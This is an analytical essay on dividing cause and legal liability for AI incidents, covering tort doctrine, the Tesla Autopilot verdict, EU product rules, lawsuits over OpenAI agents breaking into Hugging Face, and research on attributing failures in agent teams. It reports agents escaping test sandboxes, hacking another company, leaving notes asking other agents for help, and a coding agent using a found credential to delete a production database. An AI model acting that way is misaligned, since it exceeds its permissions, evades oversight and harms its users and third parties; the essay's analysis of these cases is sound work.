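People, rather than automatic monitors, also reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of these reports first went to the wrong team, and the average incident took about 70% longer to bring under control than in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the high share of human reports to the services being new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software. Users can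 rarely tell which layer is at fault, as the complaints about Claude in 2025 showed, so the choice of the first team may be little more than a guess.

When an incident fitted several categories, Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent one. This keeps the percentages simple but hides the cases in which several causes were necessary. A code bug was the most prominent cause in 21.5% of incidents, but the share in which one was necessary could be much higher. Software that attributes an agent's failure to a single step would hide the same information. An incident form could avoid this by listing every cause that seems to have been necessary, and separately recording what ended the harm and what would prevent a repeat.

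## Dividing legal liability among makers and operators

Courts rarely have to pick a single root cause. A judge or jury can find that several companies caused the same harm, excuse those whose part was too remote, and make the rest share the damages. The victim of an AI incident has to prove only that a particular defendant's failure was among the causes, and doesn't have to show whether the model, the permissions or the server was the one that failed.

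### From cause to share

Most accident claims are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. To decide whether that failure caused the harm, courts usually start with the but-for test: would the harm have happened without the failure? Any number of failures can pass this test, so a careless defendant can't avoid liability by pointing to another failure.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and burned Anderson's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have burned the property. California's courts now use a "substantial factor" test in ordinary cases as well. Their standard jury instruction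 defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. The instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the two tests usually give the same result.

A factual cause can still be too remote for liability. American courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the defendant's conduct careless. Lawyers illustrate this with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the injury, because handing her the gun was careless due to the risk that she would shoot someone. Someone else's act can also relieve a defendant of liability, but usually only if that act was hard to foresee. Whoever left Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset before July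 2026 could not easily argue that an intruder's use of them was hard to foresee.

Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, which weakens a developer's argument that even its own engineers can't predict exactly what a model will do. It would probably be enough that OpenAI could foresee that a model being tested for hacking skill, with its filters off and a path to the internet, might attack outsiders, even if nobody there foresaw an attack through Hugging Face's dataset processing.

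In most American states, the jury then gives each party a percentage of the fault. The court subtracts the victim's own share, if any, from the award. Jurors weigh how careless each party was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, the jury's percentages have to add up to 100 and don't come from a formula.

State law determines who bears the loss when one of the liable parties can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one liable party, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, and the victim loses the shares of those who can't pay. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as repair costs and lost earnings, and several liability to pain and suffering. The choice of rule matters a good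 deal when one of the causes is free software that an unpaid volunteer maintains.

### A jury divides the fault for a Tesla crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a recent example of this division for a partly automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The case produced the first federal jury verdict about a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

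In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for nearly all of the $129 million, less some credit for the settlement.

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not depend on its share of the fault. Tesla's total liability of $243 million is therefore almost twice the value of the whole loss, although the jury considered Tesla the less responsible party.

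The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three safeguards around its automation: a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Companies that run AI agents face similar choices when they decide where an agent may act, who supervises it and what stops it.

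Florida's courts have two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several other trade associations joined, argues that Tesla's car passes both. The brief contends that the plaintiffs could not name a car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash, and that the driver, McGee, had overridden the safety features by pressing the accelerator. It also argues that braking for objects off the road could have made cars stop for phantom threats and cause other collisions.

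The Chamber's strongest argument is that if adding one safety feature makes a maker liable for omitting three more, the maker may decide to add none. But this argument does not fully support the Chamber's position, because a driver who trusts Autopilot may take risks he would not take in an ordinary car. It was for the jury to decide whether McGee did so and whether Tesla's marketing encouraged it.

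Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) similarly argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

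A jury does not explain in its verdict why a party's share is 33% rather than 20% or 50%. In this case, each percentage point was worth about $1.3 million in compensation. Still, the jury could record that the driver was mostly to blame and the maker partly to blame.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The law can decide who pays for an accident without deciding who was at fault. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to spend money on prevention as long as prevention costs less than the accidents.

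Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying a customer's $1 million database, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Any one of three companies could prevent this completely. The hosting company could delay every deletion by two days, at a cost of $1,000 a year for each customer. The customer could restrict the agent's passwords for $3,000 a year. The model's developer could retrain the model for $5 million a year. If retraining would protect 10,000 such customers, it would cost $500 a year for each, half what the hosting company would spend. The developer would then be the cheapest avoider and should bear the loss, even though the hosting company's option costs the least when only one customer is counted.

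The cheapest avoider of a harm from a general-purpose model depends on how many other people use the model in the same way. A court hearing one customer's claim usually won't know that number. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested an easier test, asking who was best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the result. For harms from a model's own conduct, this is often the developer, who has the test results and can change the training, but not when the dangerous decision was giving the agent a particular password.

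In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Lior also doubts that courts must always look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

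A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes that whoever deploys an AI model should be as liable for its actions as for their own. The law would treat OpenAI as though it had hacked Hugging Face. Where liability depends on intent, a court would consider whether the AI intended the act, even if nobody at the company did. The post argues that giving one party full responsibility leads it to reduce the harm, whereas a fault rule encourages paperwork that makes the company look blameless.

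Holding "whoever deploys" fully liable would be simple in the July incident, when OpenAI both built and ran the model. When one company supplies the model, another supplies the agent, and a third gives the agent a task, "whoever deploys" could describe at least two of them. Holding one party fully responsible also gives the others less reason to be careful. A customer who knows that the agent's supplier will pay for any deletion has less reason to restrict the agent's passwords, unless the customer's own carelessness reduces the award.

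The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for the development and release of general-purpose models. He expects tort law to govern these activities for as long as regulation stays light. Negligence liability can apply to every party that was careless, but not to those that took sensible precautions. However, it is hard to prove, because the victim has to show what reasonable care would have required inside a company whose training records and test logs they have never seen.

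### When the model is a component

Product liability offers the victim a way around some of that difficulty, because a seller can be liable for a defective product without having been careless in the ordinary sense. But the company that made the finished product may have bought most of it from others. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence American courts, dealt with this in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A company that sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

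- the component was defective in itself, and the defect caused the harm; or
- the seller substantially participated in building the component into the design of the product, this made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

If a component is sound and its supplier did not design the finished product, the maker of the finished product bears the liability alone. DuPont sold Teflon to a firm that used it in jaw implants, which broke down in patients' jaws. Courts refused to hold DuPont liable because Teflon was a sound material with many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants.

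A model developer would like its model to be treated as a raw material like Teflon, whose supplier is generally not liable when another company makes a defective product from it. If a deployer connects a general-purpose model to a payroll system without any checks, the developer can argue that the model worked as described and that the deployer built a bad product with it. This argument is weaker if the developer's engineers helped design the connection, or if the model tends to break explicit limits in any setting, which looks more like a defect in the model itself. Prompt injection is hard to classify as either a defect or a known property of the material. Every language model is vulnerable to it, so it resembles a known property that the buyer has to design around, but no buyer can do so completely.

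All this assumes that an AI system is a product. American product liability developed around physical goods, and software companies have often argued that they sell services or publish speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued after his suicide, which she blamed partly on a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a service, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida treated it as a product for her claims because those claims focused on specific design features, as the National Law Review explains. The judge did not extend this to the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's messages. The judge also let claims continue against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component and substantially participated in building it into the chatbot, the second situation in section 5.

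The court ruled only that the claims could proceed if the mother's allegations were true. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot was defective. A larger test may come from California. The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and reinforced users' delusions.

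If other courts follow *Garcia*, claims about a design choice, such as a missing age check or an agent that deletes files without asking, will be more likely to succeed than claims about what the model wrote. That favours claims about the tooling layer, so the number of successful claims about each layer would not be a reliable measure of how often each layer fails.

### The July break-in in California's courts

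Hugging Face was the obvious claimant after the July hack, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for complete traces of the agents' activity for researchers to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to develop defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The traces might do more for prevention than damages would. But without a claim from Hugging Face, a court is unlikely to divide the loss among OpenAI, JFrog, the account holders and Hugging Face itself.

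On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer system, or causing somebody to access it, without permission. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets certain private parties sue over a business's unlawful practices. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from unauthorised access, including by the agents it builds, and seeks no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

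LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI can object that LASST, an advocacy group that responds to AI incidents, was only doing its usual work.

The nonprofit's complaint against OpenAI relies on AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026. Under the statute, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This comes close to a legal ban on what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. The statute covers both developers and users, so it does not settle how to divide liability between them. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability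 and other parties' fault, so OpenAI could argue that JFrog's flaws contributed to the harm, but not that its own model was a separate actor.

Even with AB 316, LASST's main difficulty is the word "knowingly". Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The complaint cites OpenAI's decisions to disable the cyber safeguards and to set tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. These decisions support a claim of carelessness quite well, but wilful blindness usually requires that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The on-call staff who let the June run continue had seen agents using Artifactory as a way into OpenAI's own network,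 but that is not the same as suspecting an attack on another company. The forum post proposes counting the agents' knowledge as the company's, which would close this gap because many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. The day after the suit, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

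California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. His office has an easier task than LASST because it doesn't need to show a loss of its own and relies partly on public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

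The 80 cases could be powerful evidence, depending on their dates. Earlier escapes would help show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but later ones show only that the danger has continued. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's own account begins with an internal alert on 19 July. No court has tested these allegations.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are and of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information" and similar material. If that is accurate, the state has sued partly to find out what happened.

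Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depend on how a court counts violations, since the law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If the attack on Hugging Face were one violation, the maximum penalty for it would be $2,500. If each of the roughly 700 agents committed one, the maximum would be $1.75 million. If the court counted misleading statements to customers, the number of violations could be much higher.

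LASST and Bonta both trace the harm to OpenAI's decisions to remove safeguards, use a leaky test environment and carry on after warnings. Neither spends much effort on whether the model, the tools or the infrastructure failed.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) answers some of these questions. It replaces the 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law.

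Under the directive, software is a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's being a product doesn't make its words one. The directive exempts software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which includes much open-source work. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company, not the volunteer developer, is liable for it.

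A component can be a physical part, a program or a "related service". A related service is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim against both the product's maker and the component's maker. This applies to components within the product maker's control, which are those it installs or authorises others to install or connect.

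Suppose a company sells a household robot and lets owners connect an approved AI assistant made by another firm. The assistant's developer sends out a faulty update, and the robot wrecks a kitchen. Both companies could be liable. If the owner had connected an unapproved assistant instead, the robot's maker would have a good defence.

The new rules also treat a manufacturer's control as lasting longer than the old rules did. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A component maker has a defence, similar to the American one, if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's maker gave it.

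The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps with the evidence. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if the claimant shows any of the following:

- the defendant failed to disclose the evidence;
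- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In practice, a family suing over a home robot would not have to work out whether the model or its control software failed, because the two companies with the logs would have a strong incentive to explain.

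When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are liable jointly and severally. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the victim can collect, so a manufacturer is still liable when a hacker exploits a defect in its product. The victim's own fault can reduce the award. The companies divide the liability among themselves afterwards under national law, but a small software firm can agree in advance with the maker of the finished product that the maker will not seek reimbursement from it.

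These rules are generous to the people they cover, but only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, any data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. As a company, Hugging Face would therefore have no claim under the directive even if the July break-in had happened after December 2026. In any case, OpenAI never placed its research model on the market.

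A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered fault-based claims, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI must rely on contracts and on the fault rules of 27 countries.

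### A deleted database

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental businesses. Four companies had a part in it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the sequence publicly. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a credential that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command to Railway's interface, which carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the live data and its recent backups, and all of it was deleted within about nine seconds.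 Crane's customers had no booking records for people arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface to delay deletions.

The loss probably would not have happened if the model had stopped and asked, the agent had blocked destructive commands, the credential had carried narrower powers, or the interface had delayed deletions. Separate backups would have made it far less serious. An American court could treat the absence of each safeguard as a cause. The table sets out the arguments a claimant could make, though no court has ruled on them.

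| Company | Its part | PocketOS's possible claim in the US | If the victim were a private person in the EU, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model) | The model chose to delete the volume | Negligence in training; liability as a component maker if the model itself was defective | Liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
| Cursor's maker (agent) | The agent could run a destructive command without approval | Negligence or defective design | Liable as manufacturer if the agent was defective |
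| Railway (hosting) | No confirmation step; backups on the same volume | Negligence; breach of contract | Liable as manufacturer if its software was defective |
| PocketOS (customer) | Left a powerful credential in a file the agent could read | Its share comes off the award | The victim's own fault can reduce the award |

Foreseeability would be fairly easy to show, because an agent from another company, Replit, had deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, and the case was widely known among programmers. That helps a claim against the three suppliers, but it also makes it harder for PocketOS to argue that it had no reason to restrict its credentials.

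The bigger obstacle in the United States is the economic loss rule. Courts generally don't let a business recover purely financial losses in negligence or product liability if nobody was injured and no other property was damaged. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to local businesses that had lost income after a gas leak drove residents away. PocketOS could argue that its data was property, but courts have disagreed about whether data qualifies, mostly in insurance disputes. The car rental companies would have an even weaker claim against the three suppliers because the lost database was not theirs. They would probably have to sue PocketOS under their contracts with it.

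In Europe the result depends almost entirely on who the victim is. If a private person used the same agent on a family photo archive after the new rules begin, and it deleted the photos, they could claim against any supplier whose product was defective, with help from the presumptions. PocketOS could not claim for its loss because it is a company and used the data for business. Even the private person might get little if the photos could be restored from a backup for free.

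Contracts can change the result more than any of these doctrines. Suppose a customer loses $200,000 in a case like this one, and a California jury puts 40% of the fault on the customer, 30% on the hosting provider, 25% on the agent's maker and 5% on the model's developer. If the court accepts the claim, the customer recovers the suppliers' combined 60% share, or $120,000, and can collect all of it from any one of the three.

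Standard terms for business software commonly exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. If the customer paid $240 for the agent and $2,400 for hosting that year, those two suppliers would owe at most $2,640 between them. A customer who reaches the model through someone else's agent may have no contract with the model's developer, and so no cap on the developer's liability, although the economic loss rule may block the claim. A developer that a jury found 5% to blame could, in principle, owe more than anyone else.

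American courts do not enforce every such term. California, for example, does not let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury. Under the European directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. But courts usually enforce the caps between businesses, and a small customer has to accept them or go without the product. A bank that spends millions with the same hosting provider can negotiate a higher cap, separate backups and a promise to preserve logs after an incident.

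## Whether different classifiers reach the same answer

Researchers can test whether people apply incident categories consistently by having several people label the same files independently and comparing the results. A jury's verdict is harder to check. The jury in the Key Largo crash case put 33% of the fault on Tesla, but no second jury decided the same case, so it is unknown whether another jury would have agreed.

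### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two classifiers choose the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators each sort 100 incidents by main cause, and each labels 90 "AI" and 10 "human". Both choose "AI" for 82 incidents and "human" for 2, so they agree on 84%. But two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 82% on average, with both choosing "AI" in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and "human" in 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

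Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two annotators' kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. This low score reflects a real problem, because they agreed on only two of the 18 incidents that at least one of them called "human". If each had used both labels equally often, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

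Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two classifiers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. Researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial", but this is only a convention, and values from different sets of cases are hard to compare.

Two annotators can agree on the labels for most AI incidents by chance. Of the 988 incidents with MIT's labels in the AI Incident Database, 958 are labelled "after release" for timing. Two annotators who labelled timing at random in those proportions would agree on 94% of incidents. If they did the same for the field that names the main cause, using that field's proportions, they would agree on 58%.

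### One flaw in several classes

*A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) examined three schemes for classifying security flaws and found that the same flaw could go into several classes under each scheme. Bishop and Bailey wanted a classification that worked like the classification of animals, in which two animals of the same species always end up in the same place. People could then count the known flaws of each kind and work on the most common.

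The class assigned to a flaw depended on the classifier's point of view and on the level of abstraction. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that is too short, and an attacker uses the overflow to run commands. The program's author would say that the program failed to check the length of the input. The operating system's designer might say that the computer ran data as if it were code. Both are right, but their descriptions suggest different repairs. Similarly, two people who understand a flaw in the same way can choose entries at different levels of abstraction in CWE, the catalogue of software mistakes.

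A failure that spans a model, a tool and a server can be seen from even more points of view. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent left a note in the Artifactory repository asking other agents for a file. An engineer running the repository would see that a valid credential had saved a file and that nothing had failed. The designer of the sandboxes would see that the shared credential had broken their isolation. The people training the model would see that an agent had looked for help it was not supposed to have. The level of abstraction matters too, since one note looks like an ordinary upload, and the message board can be seen only by looking at many notes together.

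*Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) later proposed breaking each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions". Preventing those conditions can prevent flaws that nobody has found yet. The approach also seems promising for AI incidents, because investigators who might never agree on whether the note was a model failure could easily agree that the sandboxes shared a credential and that the agent used it to ask for help.

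### Security experts disagree about boundaries

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) at work score the severity of software flaws consistently. Each of the 196 survey participants scored four flaws from one of two sets under version 3.1.

Participants agreed least on "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. For each of the five flaws analysed, about 60% of participants answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed". Two participants picked at random would agree about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if both had tossed coins.

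The choice of scope can change the score considerably. The Dutch cybersecurity agency gave the Artifactory token flaw of July 2026 a score of 8.8 ("high"), with scope unchanged. Had it set only scope differently, to "changed", the score would have been 9.9 ("critical").

Participants also disagreed about where an attack comes from. A malicious PDF may arrive by email but does its damage when a program on the victim's computer opens it. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw of this kind, around 60% called the attack local and 40% called it a network attack. Each group was describing a different stage of the same attack, which is the difficulty Bishop and Bailey described.

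Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating than before. Depending on the flaw, between 34% and 56% changed their rating.

The results probably make CVSS look worse than it is overall, because Wunder and colleagues chose measures that experts had already called troublesome. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Version 4 of CVSS has since dropped the scope measure, but the scorer still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

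### Checking the labels in incident databases

People who label AI incidents often settle their differences by discussion, as researchers did for the 499 cases in Li and colleagues' study. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it doesn't show whether another pair of researchers would have reached the same conclusion. Testing that requires measuring agreement before the discussion starts.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. However, it gives no figures, and the supporting article is forthcoming.

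That comparison is encouraging only if the experts agree well with each other, because a mediocre classifier can match experts who often disagree about how serious a harm was. For each type of harm, the "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the 13 types, so a classifier that rated everything "negligible" would have high raw agreement with the experts. A kappa for each type of harm would be more useful than an overall percentage.

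### Failures in teams of agents

Researchers have studied classification most closely for teams of AI agents that divide up a task, because the agents' messages provide a written record. MAST, a taxonomy of these teams' failures, has 14 failure modes in three groups. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues developed it from 150 records of agents at work, and agreement among expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88.

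That agreement is very high, but MAST's labels mostly describe symptoms. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered. They assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, which had five different kinds of origin, including an agent making up a fact, an agent making a bad decision, and a manager passing on the wrong task. Two annotators could therefore agree on the label every time without learning what to repair. The counts are provisional because they used a language model to trace the origins and have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators.

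Other taxonomies have produced less agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 failures, with a kappa of 0.57 for the exact combination of categories and 0.37 for the category covering repeated or stalled progress. An agent that tries again may be persistent or stuck, and the log doesn't show when one becomes the other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts had a kappa of 0.40 on whether agents had grounded their statements, for example by checking facts before relying on them.

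### Naming the agent and the step

A label is more useful for repairs if it identifies the agent that failed and the step at which it failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models can identify both. It contains 184 failures, which three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling. In each one they looked for the decisive mistake, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Before discussing the cases, the experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels.

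The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter records, a model given the whole record at once did worse at finding the step than random guessing, which was right 19% of the time.

The methods did better when Zhang and colleagues added up the results. On the long records, all three methods agreed with the experts on which agent was most often at fault. That would help a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it would not justify blaming that agent for a particular incident.

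Newer models are much better at this task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long records and the right step in 36%. On the short records it scored 67% and 51%. The step is still much harder to identify than the agent, but OpenAI's o1 had found the right step in just 14% of the long records in 2025. That gain is large even though the percentages suggest that the test had only 28 long records, so each one changes the score by 3.6 points.

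Missing evidence is part of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records. Their main method found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17% when the inputs and the description of the system were removed. It found the agent in 66% and the step in 30% when it had the complete record, and the step in 33% when it could also rerun parts of the task. A developer who keeps only an agent's outputs therefore makes the finer label, the step, much less reliable.

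### The rule can decide who is blamed

Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, accepts it. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is responsible, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the checker is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. Both rules are reasonable, but two annotators using different ones would disagree even with perfect evidence.

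Wang and colleagues use a third rule and look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, even if it was only a wrong assumption in a plan. They compared their results with the experts' labels for 88 of the Who&When failures. They chose the same step as the experts in 40 cases, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11.

Two classifiers could give accurate accounts of the July break-in that reflect badly on different people. One looking for the earliest fault would trace the break-in to the models' training in the spring, while one looking for the last missed chance to recover would point to the staff who restarted the tests on 7 July, or to Hugging Face's slow alerts.

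Annotators who share a rule agree fairly well. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, before the annotators discussed their uncertain cases. Annotators without a shared rule disagree much more. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 records, and gave them no guidance about what the agents should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it starting with code.

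These figures leave out all the steps that nobody marked, so they understate overall agreement. Agreement also depends on the task. When the three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* had to choose a single point of failure, they all chose the same one in 74% of cases.

In and colleagues conclude that many failures have no single step to blame. This seems right when several mistakes were each necessary for the failure. If one expert names the first mistake and another names the second, both are correct, but kappa counts this as disagreement. In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them. That gives an engineer a sensible place to start, although an obvious mistake may get more votes than a subtle one that did more damage.

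### Agreement on the wrong answer

Classifiers can also agree because the form they use leaves out the right answer. Wang and colleagues searched the Who&When records and found that 26 of the 58 long runs had a technical fault, in which a model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

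Who&When had no label for a failure in the surrounding software, so the experts who labelled these 25 runs had to name an agent. They named the orchestrator in 4 runs and another agent in 21. These labels are not necessarily wrong, because an agent may well have made an earlier mistake in many of the runs. But a model that matches the experts perfectly will also never attribute a failure to the surrounding software.

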